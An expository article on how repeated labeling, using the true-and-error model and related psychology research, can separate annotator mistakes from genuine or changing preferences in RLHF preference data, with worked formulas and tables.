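# Repeated labeling to separate annotator error from changing preferences

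## Why is one label per comparison not enough?

Repeated labeling means asking the same person to judge the same item more than once. Researchers in medicine and psychology use it to find out how consistent a rater's judgments are. It matters for AI because developers train language models by paying people to choose the better of two responses and adjusting the model toward their choices. Someone who picks response A today may well pick response B when shown the same pair again. The reversal may be a mistake or a change of mind, and a developer who wants to treat the two differently in training first needs a way to tell them apart.

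### From choices to a reward model

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses make a comparison, and the annotator's pick is its label. Some comparisons are easy. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert compares a sentence about Rayleigh scattering with one that attributes the sky's blue color to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Other comparisons have no right answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

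Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of this procedure that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who each ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once to speed up the work. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, one for each pair, so each pair gets only one label from that ranking.

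The labels then go into a reward model, a model that learns to give each response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability of picking A is the logistic function of A's score minus B's, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. If A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.15, the difference is 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and the probability of picking A is 1/(1 + 0.43), or 0.70.

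Training reverses this calculation by searching for the scores that make the labels most probable. It does this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator picked. With the scores just given, the loss is 0.36 for a label of A and 1.20 for a label of B. If 70 annotators out of 100 pick A and 30 pick B, the total loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.70/0.30), which is 0.85 again. A flexible enough reward model therefore reproduces the share of labels on each side, whatever produced that share. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

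### Why labels conflict

People who label the same comparison often pick different responses, and they do so for at least four reasons.

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read disputed comparisons from two datasets and traced many of the disputes to response format, personal taste, and refusals, where annotators disagree about how a model should turn down a request. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that people weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently. In such cases, each label correctly reports the annotator's true preference, meaning the option the person favors at that time.

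An annotator can also misread a response or press the wrong button, so that the label doesn't match their true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who scored the same response 47 one time and 1 another. The response only repeated the prompt, so they took the 1 as the correct score for a failed response and the 47 as a sign of careless reading.

Preferences can also change. Another annotator in the same data gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Such an answer can look balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suppose that a different reading stood out each time. If so, both scores were right when the annotator gave them. Lambert likewise lists drift during and after labeling among the ways real preferences break the assumptions of utility theory.

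The annotator may also have no preference at all. Survey researchers call an answer given without one a non-attitude. The idea goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. In the most extreme case in the feedback data, one annotator scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the model's greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 annotators the option to say they had no preference on 720 comparisons, and 20 percent of the labels expressed no clear preference. Many interfaces leave this option out, so a label from an annotator with no preference looks like any other. The eight-point scale used for the early Claude models had no midpoint, and most developers reduce whatever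 they collect to one chosen and one rejected response, as Lambert explains.

The three examples from Ghafouri and colleagues look the same in the raw data because each shows different scores for one response. The researchers told them apart by reading the content and asking whether it gave anyone a basis for a preference. That is a plausible way to sort 44 cases, but it depends on the reader's judgment. Knowing the source of a disagreement isn't enough to tell the cases apart either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. An unclear instruction is a problem with the task, but it may produce random variation if one annotator guesses and systematic variation if another adopts an unusual reading and sticks to it.

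### What one label per person leaves open

Suppose that each annotator labels a comparison once. Let p be the true share, the share of annotators who truly prefer response A. Let e be the error rate, the probability that a label is the opposite of the annotator's true preference, and let it be the same whichever response the annotator prefers. A label for A can come about in two ways. The annotator prefers A and reports it correctly, with probability p(1−e), or prefers B and slips, with probability (1−p)e. The share of labels for A is therefore

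P = p(1−e) + (1−p)e.

This is one equation with two unknowns. Take a comparison on which 70 percent of the labels favor A:

| True share p | Error rate e | Correct labels for A | Mistaken labels for A | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the top row, three in ten annotators truly prefer B and nobody makes a mistake. In the bottom row, everyone prefers A and every label for B is a mistake. Any error rate from 0 to 0.30 fits the observed labels for some true share p. Hiring more annotators does not help, because ten thousand labels would estimate P to within about one percentage point but p could still be anywhere between 0.70 and 1.

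Changing preferences and non-attitudes can also produce the same P. If every annotator prefers A on seven days out of ten and B on the other three, P is again 0.70, with no errors and no lasting difference between people. P is also 0.70 if 40 percent of annotators prefer A and the other 60 percent have no preference and pick at random, with half of them choosing A.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* They assume that each annotator has a stable type, which fixes how likely that person is to favor either response or neither. They also assume that annotators who favor neither response choose between the two with equal probability when forced to pick. Single anonymous labels then determine only the overall balance between the two responses. The amount of lasting disagreement between annotators and the share of answers with no preference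 behind them can take any pair of values within a region. Their example uses a balance of 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, the 70 percent case in the table. They show that when two situations produce the same labels, any statistical test that uses only those labels has at least a 50 percent chance of error in one of the two.

When annotators' preferences differ, estimating each annotator's reliability from all the other comparisons they labeled doesn't separate error from taste. A careless annotator and an attentive one with unusual taste both often disagree with the majority, so the estimate marks both as unreliable. The method can work if everyone has the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard preference model makes this assumption.

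### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Developers usually check the quality of labels by giving the same comparisons to two people and counting how often they agree. Stiennon and colleagues found 72 percent agreement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang and colleagues later found 72.6 percent among the contractors who produced their training data and 77.3 percent in a separate group. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent on 300 samples. Dsouza and Kovatchev, who deliberately left "quality" undefined in their instructions, found 59 percent.

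None of these figures separates error from taste. Two annotators who label a comparison independently agree with probability P² + (1−P)². For P = 0.70 that is 0.58 in every row of the table, because the expression depends only on P, not on p or e. If every comparison had the same split, InstructGPT's 72.6 percent agreement would mean that about 84 percent of labels were on the majority side. The other 16 percent could all be errors or all be honest minority preferences.

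Pooling labels from several annotators does not separate error from differences in preference. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three people, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. Majority voting removes both mistakes and minority preferences, so either could explain the gain. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95 percent agreement, but discussion can change people's preferences as well as correct misreadings.

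Asking the same annotator again gives different information from asking a second annotator, because differences in taste between people no longer affect the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as a separate way of monitoring annotators, alongside comparing their labels with an expert's. In the top row of the table, two different annotators disagree 42 percent of the time, but an annotator who sees the comparison again never gives a different label. In the bottom row, two different annotators also disagree 42 percent of the time, and the same annotator gives a different label equally often.

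Saravanan and colleagues expressed this contrast as an identity. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and take each annotator's average label on the comparison. The variance of these averages across annotators measures lasting disagreement. The rate at which labels from different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which labels from the same annotator disagree, equals half that variance. This difference is 0.42 in the top row and zero in the bottom one. They tested the theory only on synthetic data, and it assumes that an annotator's type stays fixed while each label is a fresh draw. The difference therefore isolates lasting differences between people but does not distinguish among slips, passing changes of preference and random picks. Separating slips from changes requires some control over whether the second label comes in the same session (a repeat) or a later one (a retest).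 The true-and-error model, from research on risky choice, relies on that difference in timing.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should report both how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with their own earlier labels. If annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own labels, the labels probably reflect differing perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous, the task is hard or the work is careless. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to validate this interpretation by having two trained researchers class items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the classes were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The trial was small, with 16 annotators and 50 items for each of four tasks, and on some tasks the two researchers hardly agreed with each other,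 so the result is only weak evidence against self-agreement as a measurement. It is still a good reason not to infer the cause of disagreement from the two agreement figures alone.

### How seldom anyone asks twice

Few feedback datasets contain the labels this analysis needs. For most comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues collected a label from only one contractor to limit cost, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely re-rates the same output. They used PRISM and PluriHarms instead because they could match similar items that one person had rated. Both datasets consist of numerical scores for single items, so they provide only indirect evidence about choices between two responses.

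Studies outside feedback data also rarely report how far annotators agree with themselves. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for studies that report this measure. They found 56 among more than 80,000 papers, less than 0.07 percent, and over half of the 56 concerned machine translation. The percentage exaggerates the neglect because the measure is irrelevant to many papers in the archive, but the count is still tiny. The search also predates the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show what developers have done with feedback data since.

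Most of the 56 papers would be of limited use for separating error from change. Fifteen give too little information to work out how much time passed between the two labels, and most of the others repeated items within one session. The papers that give a reason for collecting second labels usually cite quality control. None of the papers suggests that an annotator's inconsistency might be valid or informative in itself. Yet when Abercrombie and colleagues called annotators back after two weeks, the annotators changed about a quarter of their labels.

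## How do two labels in one session reveal the error rate?

One label per annotator gives one equation with two unknowns, the true share p and the error rate e. Repeating the same comparison in the same session gives a second equation. If an annotator's true preference stays the same throughout the session, a reversal must involve a mistake, so the reversal rate measures the error rate. The true-and-error model, which comes from psychology, puts this idea into equations. Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues use it to study how people choose between gambles. The equations don't require the options to be gambles, so they apply equally well to two responses from a language model.

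### What the model assumes

An annotator labels a comparison early in a session and again later, after other comparisons. The model's main assumption is that the annotator's true preference is the same both times. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, regards this as an approximation that holds for brief sessions. The researcher decides how brief the session should be. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, made the assumption for blocks of trials, and their participants worked through several blocks in a sitting of up to an hour and a half. If a preference changes within the chosen period, the model counts the resulting reversals as errors.

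Birnbaum's examples of error include misreading the problem, misremembering it, failing to put the information together properly, forgetting the decision and pressing the wrong button. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on another. They attribute such variation to passing conditions such as fatigue or distraction. This is plausible for a factual claim, since an annotator's knowledge of the planets is unlikely to change within an hour. A preference between two poems about a goldfish could change more easily, so it is riskier to assume that differing labels there are due to error.

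The model also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on the first presentation does not change the probability of a mistake on the second. The probability of two mistakes is then e². An annotator who remembers the first label and repeats it breaks this assumption.

Finally, e must be below one half. Without this limit, a comparison with p = 0.83 and e = 0.20 would have the same expected label frequencies as one with p = 0.17 and e = 0.80, where most annotators prefer B and annotators usually report the opposite of what they prefer. In the simplest version of the model, e is also the same whichever response the annotator prefers.

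### From reversals to the error rate

Two labels can come out in four ways: AA, AB, BA or BB. An annotator who prefers A gives AA by making no mistakes, with probability (1−e)². An annotator who prefers B gives AA by making two, with probability e². The same reasoning applies to BB, so

P(AA) = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²

P(BB) = pe² + (1−p)(1−e)².

An annotator who prefers A gives AB by reporting correctly and then slipping. One who prefers B gives AB by slipping and then reporting correctly. Each sequence has one correct label and one mistake, so each has probability e(1−e), and

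P(AB) = p(1−e)e + (1−p)e(1−e) = e(1−e).

P(BA) is the same. Adding the two gives the reversal rate:

R = 2e(1−e).

The reversal rate does not depend on the true share p. It is the same whether annotators all prefer A or are evenly divided, as long as they make mistakes equally often in both cases.

Here are the three situations from the previous section, now with the repeat added.

| True share p | Error rate e | AA | AB | BA | BB | Reversal rate R |
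|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The reversal rates tell the three situations apart. To get from an observed reversal rate to the error rate, solve the quadratic equation for e:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, equal to one minus the first, but it is above the limit of one half. In Birnbaum and Bahra's example, a reversal rate of 32 percent means an error rate of 0.20. In Birnbaum's example, 18 percent means 0.10. The error rate is more than half the reversal rate because an annotator who makes the same mistake twice shows no reversal, which happens 4 percent of the time when e = 0.20.

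Once e is known, the share of labels for A gives the true share. The earlier equation, P = p(1−e) + (1−p)e, can be rearranged as P = e + p(1−2e), so

p = (P − e) / (1 − 2e).

With P = 0.70 and e = 0.20, this is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. Errors move the share of labels toward one half, and the formula reverses that shift.

The correction becomes unreliable when e is large, because dividing by 1−2e magnifies any sampling error in P. If P is off by one percentage point, the estimate of p is off by 1.7 points when e is 0.20 and by 5 points when e is 0.40. At e = 0.50 the labels are coin tosses, so p can't be estimated from them, however many there are.

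Two options may look close in value under the Bradley–Terry rule because true preferences are divided or because people often mix the options up. The rule does not separate these two cases, as Schramm (2020) explains in *The individual true and error model*. The true-and-error model uses probabilities of preferring and of erring instead of scores, and it uses reversals between repeated labels to tell the cases apart.

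### Jane, Joe and Jake

Birnbaum and Bahra explain the method with invented participants. They wanted to know whether people ever truly prefer a worse gamble or choose it only by mistake. One of their gambles offers a 90 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $14 and a 5 percent chance of $12. The other offers an 85 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $90 and a 10 percent chance of $12. The first is better in the sense that, for any amount, it is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more. Many people still choose the second.

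The cases carry over directly to annotators. Suppose each annotator labels one comparison twice in each of 20 sessions, and let A be the response that a developer would expect nobody to prefer. The counts are Birnbaum and Bahra's:

| Annotator | AA | AB | BA | BB | Labels for A | Reversal rate | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 33% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Joe | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
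| Jake | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 50% | 0.80 | none | none |

Jane picks A a third of the time, which looks like a real minority preference. But she reverses herself in 9 sessions out of 20, so her error rate is about 0.34. If she always preferred B, she would still make two mistakes in the same session with probability 0.34², or about 0.12. That comes to 2.3 sessions out of 20, and she gave AA in 2. Her labels for A are therefore compatible with a true share of zero. (The formula for p gives a slightly negative number, which can only be sampling error, so the estimate is zero.)

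The results are compatible with a true share of zero, but twenty sessions with this much error cannot rule out an occasional real preference for A. If the true share were 0.20 and the error rate were the same, we would expect 3.6 AA sessions, and a count of 2 would not be unusual.

Joe picks A slightly less often than Jane, but he is much more consistent. His 4 reversals imply an error rate of 0.11, so if he always preferred B, he would give AA in only about 1.3 percent of sessions, or 0.25 of his 20 sessions on average. He gave AA in four, and the probability of four or more would be below one in a thousand. The estimated share of sessions in which he truly preferred A is 0.24, or about five of the 20. Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that someone like Joe may have learned to choose the better gamble during the study.

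A developer who looked only at the share of labels would have ranked Jane and Joe in the wrong order. An unusual label suggests a real preference when it comes up twice in one session more often than mistakes alone would produce. The same comparison can suggest that unusual labels are mistakes. Another invented participant, Jill, gives AA in 13 sessions, reverses herself in 6 and gives BB in one. One in five of her labels is B, but Birnbaum and Bahra estimate her true share for A at 1.

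Jake's counts do not fit the model. AB and BA should be equally common, because each needs one mistake, but he has 2 of one and 14 of the other. If the two were equally likely, the probability of a split at least that extreme in the same direction would be 0.002. He also reverses himself in 16 of the 20 sessions. Even an annotator who tossed a coin for each label would reverse only half the time on average, and would have a 0.006 probability of 16 or more reversals. No error rate solves the equation for R = 0.80, because 1 − 2R is negative.

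Something systematic must be producing Jake's reversals. One possibility is that he usually clicks the response on the left and the repeat always swaps the two sides. Birnbaum swapped the positions in his study and notes that a participant who pressed the same button every time would never agree with themselves.

### How much the test can catch

The four counts have a fixed total, so only three can vary freely. Estimating p and e uses two, which leaves only one test of the model, whether AB and BA are equally common. The reversal rate also should not exceed 2P(1−P), the rate at which two unrelated labels with the same overall share would disagree. For P = 0.70 this limit is 0.42, which the bottom row of the earlier table exactly reaches because everyone there has the same preference.

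These checks expose Jake, but they miss other failures. For example, if annotators change their minds within a session, and as many move from A to B as from B to A, then AB and BA stay equally common, the model still fits, and the estimate of e is too high.

Repeating several related comparisons gives a stronger test. Birnbaum had students choose between three gambles, presenting each of the three possible pairs twice in every session. The six answers can form 64 patterns. The true-and-error model uses 10 free parameters to describe them, which leaves 53 degrees of freedom to test it. The test rejected the model for 3 of 22 participants, at a threshold where chance alone would reject it for about one in 100. That is too many to attribute to chance, so the model is a good approximation for most of these people but not an exact description of everyone. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*,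 Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the true-and-error model's assumptions. According to Birnbaum, the tests correctly rejected the true-and-error model when preferences changed within a session or errors depended on each other.

A model can also fit poorly because the repeated problems are not identical. Birnbaum and Bahra put two closely matched problems in each block and treated them as repeats of a single problem. They tested 102 students, with a median estimated error rate of 0.17, and the model fitted 7 of them poorly. One of the seven chose the worse gamble 20 times out of 21 in one problem and 3 times out of 21 in the other. The researchers could not tell whether the model was wrong or the two problems were not equivalent. A feedback study that repeats the identical comparison would avoid this difficulty.

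### Where the model comes from

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) described the earliest version of this error model in order to reject it. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, they asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. In one pair, the first bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and the second had a 33 percent chance of winning $16. People often chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. To see whether unreliable answers alone could explain this, Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that each person had the same true preference in both tasks, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing.

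This "null model" failed much as it does for Jake. In the first experiment, with 173 students, people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. Solving the equations gave p(1−p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1−p) is at most 0.25 for any probability p. Two further experiments gave 0.315 and 0.270. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people process the bets differently in the two tasks.

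Their design compares two kinds of question instead of repeating the same one. Birnbaum dates the use of repeats to his own work in 2004, which showed that researchers can estimate a separate error rate for each choice problem by repeating it within a session. Researchers had previously tended to assume that every problem had the same error rate, or to count as error whatever their preferred theory failed to predict. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) later released *TEMAP2.R*, a free program for fitting the model, including a version in which the error rate depends on which option the person truly prefers.

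### One annotator or many

The 20 pairs of labels in the examples came from one annotator in 20 sessions. They could equally have come from 20 annotators in one session each. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca explain that the mathematics is the same in both cases but that the results mean different things.

In the individual version, p is the share of one annotator's sessions in which that person truly prefers A, and the error rate is that annotator's own. A value of p between 0 and 1 means that the annotator's preference changed from session to session, perhaps because of mood or something learned in the meantime. In the group version, p is the share of annotators who truly prefer A during their one session, and a value between 0 and 1 means that annotators have different preferences. This version uses one error rate for everyone who labeled the comparison.

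If Joe's counts came from 20 different annotators, e would still be 0.11 and p would still be 0.24, but p would now mean that about five of the 20 people prefer A. We would need a retest to learn whether the same five would prefer A next week.

A group figure can also hide large differences between people. Some of Birnbaum's students had circular preferences, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The group analysis estimated that one such circle made up 9 percent of all true preference patterns. When he analyzed the students separately, three of the 22 showed that circle to a statistically significant degree, and it made up an estimated 34 to 95 percent of their true patterns.

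The group version is much easier to run for feedback data because it needs only one session per annotator. It also fits the usual purpose of a comparison, which is to find out how many people prefer each response. The individual version needs many sessions from the same person. Birnbaum's students each completed 30, though all within two hours.

### When each annotator gives few repeats

Most annotators will repeat only a handful of comparisons, so estimates for one person are almost useless. Suppose an annotator with an error rate of 0.20 repeats four comparisons. There is a 21 percent chance of no reversals, which gives an estimated error rate of zero, and a 28 percent chance of two reversals, which gives an estimate of 0.50. There is also a 10 percent chance of three or four reversals, in which case the equation has no solution.

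The simplest remedy is to add up the reversals from all annotators. Fifty annotators with four repeats each supply 200 pairs of labels, which reduces the standard error of the estimated error rate to about 0.03. The comparisons can have different true shares, because the reversal rate does not depend on p. The drawback is that pooling assigns every annotator the same error rate. If half the annotators err 10 percent of the time and half err 30 percent, the pooled estimate is 0.18, slightly below the true average of 0.20, and it does not show which annotators err more often.

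Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible values for p and e, called a prior, and use the data to narrow it. *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models* (Lee, 2018) applied this approach to 107 people who each answered two gambling problems twice, initially treating all error rates between 0 and 0.50 as equally plausible. The estimates cannot fall outside the allowed range, so negative true shares and unsolvable equations do not arise.

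Lee analyzed the group as a whole. Schramm extended the method to individuals with a hierarchical model, which assumes that people's true-preference probabilities come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from everyone's data. The less data a person has, the closer the model moves their estimate to the group's. In one set of simulations with 60 people and 12 blocks of choices each, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities was 0.010 with the hierarchical model and 0.021 with a Bayesian model that treated each person separately. With 24 blocks, the errors were 0.007 and 0.013. The hierarchical model was more accurate even when the simulated people's probabilities did not follow the distribution it assumed.

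This result has limits for feedback data. Schramm simulated at least twelve blocks for these comparisons, and few annotators will label the same items in that many sessions. His model also shares information across people only about true preferences. Every error rate has the same prior, with a mean of about 0.17, but one person's reversals don't affect the estimate of another's error rate. A labeling study meant mainly to measure error would benefit from pooling the error rates too, by estimating their distribution across annotators as the model does for true preferences.

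## How do labels from several sessions reveal a change of preference?

Repeated labels within a session measure error, but they can't show whether an annotator's preference changes from one week to the next. A retest a week later leaves time for a change, but an opposite label may still come from a slip in one of the two sessions.

Suppose that 30 percent of retested comparisons get opposite labels. If preferences never change, an error rate of 0.18 would produce that figure. If annotators never make mistakes, 30 percent of true preferences must have changed. Any error rate between 0 and 0.18 also fits, with fewer changed preferences. The annotators whom Abercrombie and colleagues called back after two weeks changed about a quarter of their labels, and that figure alone could also be explained by errors, changed preferences, or a mix of both.

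Researchers can separate annotator error from changes of preference by repeating the comparison within each session as well as across sessions. The repeats within a session give an estimate of the error rate, and changes of preference would then explain any reversals between sessions beyond the number expected from error.

### Two labels in each of two sessions

Each annotator labels a comparison twice in one session and twice more in a later one. The four labels form six pairs, two within a session and four between sessions. Let W be the reversal rate for pairs within a session and B the reversal rate for pairs between sessions. (Here B is a rate, not a response.) Let d be the switch rate, the probability that an annotator's true preference differs between the two sessions.

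The relation between these rates is a derivation from the assumptions of the true-and-error model, not a finding about annotators. It also assumes that the error rate e is the same in both sessions. Take one label from each session. If the true preference is the same both times, the labels differ only when exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1−e), or W. If the true preference has changed, the labels differ when both are correct or both are mistaken, which has probability 1−W. Therefore

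B = (1−d)W + d(1−W) = W + d(1−2W)

and

d = (B − W) / (1 − 2W).

With W = 0.18 and B = 0.30, the error rate is 0.10 and the switch rate is 0.12/0.64, or about 0.19. For 1,000 annotators who each label the comparison once in each session, the expected counts are:

| | True preference unchanged | True preference changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite labels | 146 | 154 | 300 |
| Same label | 666 | 34 | 700 |
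| Total | 812 | 188 | 1,000 |

Only about half of the 300 reversals reflect a real change in preference, and we can't tell whether any particular reversal does. Subtracting W from B gives 0.12, which is too low because errors also hide some changes. The 34 annotators in the table changed their preference but gave the same label twice because one of the labels was a mistake.

The switch rate is specific to the time between sessions, so a rate measured over one week may not hold for one day. It also misses changes of mind that annotators reverse before the retest.

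Repeating the comparison in both sessions has a further advantage if annotators are more careful in one session than in the other. The two within-session rates, W₁ and W₂, then differ, and the relation becomes

1 − 2B = (1 − 2d) √((1 − 2W₁)(1 − 2W₂)).

When W₁ and W₂ are equal, this is equivalent to the earlier formula. With repeats in only one session, some of the difference in care between sessions would look like a change of preference.

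Pooling comparisons with different error rates can distort the estimate. If half the comparisons are easy (e = 0.05, d = 0.05) and half are hard (e = 0.30, d = 0.40), the average switch rate is 0.225, but the formula gives 0.11 for the pooled labels. Each comparison is weighted in proportion to 1−2W, which is 0.81 for the easy ones and 0.16 for the hard ones, so the estimate gives too little weight to the hard comparisons, where preferences change more often. Estimating d separately for easy and hard comparisons avoids the problem.

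### A fresh preference for every choice

The random-preference model explains differently why people contradict themselves. Each person has a distribution of preferences and draws from it anew for every choice. An annotator who compares a short answer with a thorough one might care more about brevity on 70 percent of readings and about thoroughness on the other 30 percent. None of the resulting labels is a mistake, because each matches what the annotator prefers at that moment. The theory of Saravanan and colleagues has the same structure, with stable types and fresh draws.

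In the random-preference model, if a person favors response A with probability q on each draw, two of their labels differ with probability 2q(1−q). For q = 0.70 that is 0.42, whether the labels are ten minutes or ten days apart, so the model predicts that W and B are equal. The true-and-error model predicts that B is larger than W whenever some preferences change between sessions.

If annotators reverse their labels clearly more often between sessions than within a session, that is evidence against independent draws from a fixed distribution, although annotators who remember their earlier label could also produce that gap. Equal rates are harder to interpret. For example, the reversal rate is 0.18 at any interval both for an annotator who never errs and favors A in 90 percent of draws and for one who always prefers A and errs 10 percent of the time.

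A good fit of the true-and-error model does not prove that reversals are mistakes. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) simulated 10,000 sessions in which every choice was an independent draw, with 65 percent of the draws favoring one side in each of three pairs of gambles. The model fitted the data well. In the fitted model, nearly all the variation was error, with one fixed set of preferences in 96 percent of sessions and error rates of about 0.35.

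In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objects that the random-preference model does not allow for mistakes. People who lift two gold coins of 100 and 105 grams, once each, have about a 20 percent chance of judging the lighter one heavier. If they choose the coin that feels heavier, some of those choices count as a true preference for less gold under the model. The same objection applies to an annotator who overlooks a false statement in a response, but it is weaker when the choice is a matter of taste.

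### Why two labels each from many people do not settle it

Collecting two labels from each of many annotators in one session isn't enough to tell the models apart. Suppose half the annotators favor A in 90 percent of their draws, the other half favor A in 10 percent, and nobody makes errors. The pooled table has 41 percent AA, 9 percent AB, 9 percent BA and 41 percent BB. The true-and-error model gives the same four figures with p = 0.50 and e = 0.10.

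Each annotator's two labels are independent draws, but the labels pooled across annotators are strongly associated. If the pooled labels were independent, each of the four patterns would have a 25 percent share. They are associated because an annotator who first chooses A probably belongs to the half who usually favor A, and so will probably choose A again.

Real data show the same association. Birnbaum analyzed the choices of 327 people who saw each of ten pairs of gambles twice. On one pair, 71 people reversed their choice, but about 146 would have reversed it if the two choices had been independent across the whole group. The true-and-error model fitted the data for all ten pairs, whereas independence fitted all ten badly. This rules out a single distribution shared by all 327 people, but each person could still have drawn from their own distribution. Birnbaum points to individual differences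 as a source of the dependence.

The two-session design avoids this weakness. Lasting differences between annotators affect W and B equally, so under the random-preference model the two rates remain equal even when the pooled labels come from many people with different distributions.

### The dispute over independence

Psychologists have argued at length about whether one person's repeated choices are independent. The argument began with the question of whether people have circular preferences. Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues had 18 people choose between pairs of gambles, 20 times for each pair, in a single session. They concluded that the results were consistent with a random-preference model without circular preferences. They analyzed how often each person chose each gamble in a pair, using a statistical test that assumed the repeated choices were independent and had constant probabilities.

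Birnbaum argued in 2011 that choice proportions don't show which choices occurred together. In one of his examples, a person's 100 sets of choices divide almost evenly among three coherent rankings: XYZ, YZX and ZXY. In another, the person never has a coherent ranking. That person chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in 66 sets, and makes the three opposite choices in the other 34. In both examples, each of the choices X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X occurs about two thirds of the time, so the two people can't be told apart from their choice proportions.

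If choices were independent, the proportions would contain all the usable information. Birnbaum therefore checked independence in Regenwetter's data by comparing each person's 20 rounds of choices. For 15 of the 18 people, rounds further apart in time were less alike. If the time between rounds made no difference, the probability of a result that lopsided would be 0.004.

Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply* (2013). They applied an existing test that counts how often a person's choice changes from one presentation of a pair to the next. Only about 3 percent of 540 tests gave a significant result, which is no more than chance would produce. They also questioned two tests that Birnbaum had introduced in 2012, one for whether reversals become more common as the gap between rounds grows and one for whether reversals on different pairs tend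 to occur together. In simulations of independent choices, these tests gave false alarms 4.2 to 6.4 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent, and the rate depended on which option the researchers coded as 1. No participant had significant results in all three sets of gambles, even though the sets alternated throughout the session.

Cha and colleagues also objected to the true-and-error model's assumption that preferences change only between blocks of trials. Participants don't know where the researcher has set the boundaries, and in Regenwetter's experiment some pairs came up a second time before others had come up once. Without the boundaries, they argued, preferences could change at any moment and the model would fit any data. They also argued that the usual version of the model, with one fixed set of true preferences, implies independent choices too.

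Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, answered that independent errors do not imply independent choices. His example is a person who chooses A both times in each of the first eight blocks and B both times in each of the next twelve. This person never reverses within a block, but independent choices with the same proportions would reverse 48 percent of the time. Under the true-and-error model, this pattern is a change of preference with no errors. The general model allows such changes and includes a single fixed set of preferences as a special case. It can be tested by repeating choices within blocks.

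Birnbaum also explained why the test that Cha and colleagues used had found so little. The test examines each pair of gambles separately, so it can't detect preferences for several pairs that change together. It is also weak with only 20 presentations. Imagine someone who truly prefers one gamble for the first ten presentations and the other for the last ten, with an error rate of 0.20. That person would change answers between consecutive presentations 6.4 times on average, compared with 9.5 times if the choices were independent with the same overall proportions. The test finds a difference only if there are five or fewer changes, so it would usually miss this complete change of preference.

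When Birnbaum extended his tests to all three sets of gambles, 29 of 108 tests were significant. Chance would produce about five, and false-alarm rates of 6.4 percent would raise that only to seven. With the three sets combined, reversals became more common with distance for 17 of the 18 people. Cha and colleagues fairly objected to using these tests to identify which individuals violate independence, but their objections don't explain the group results.

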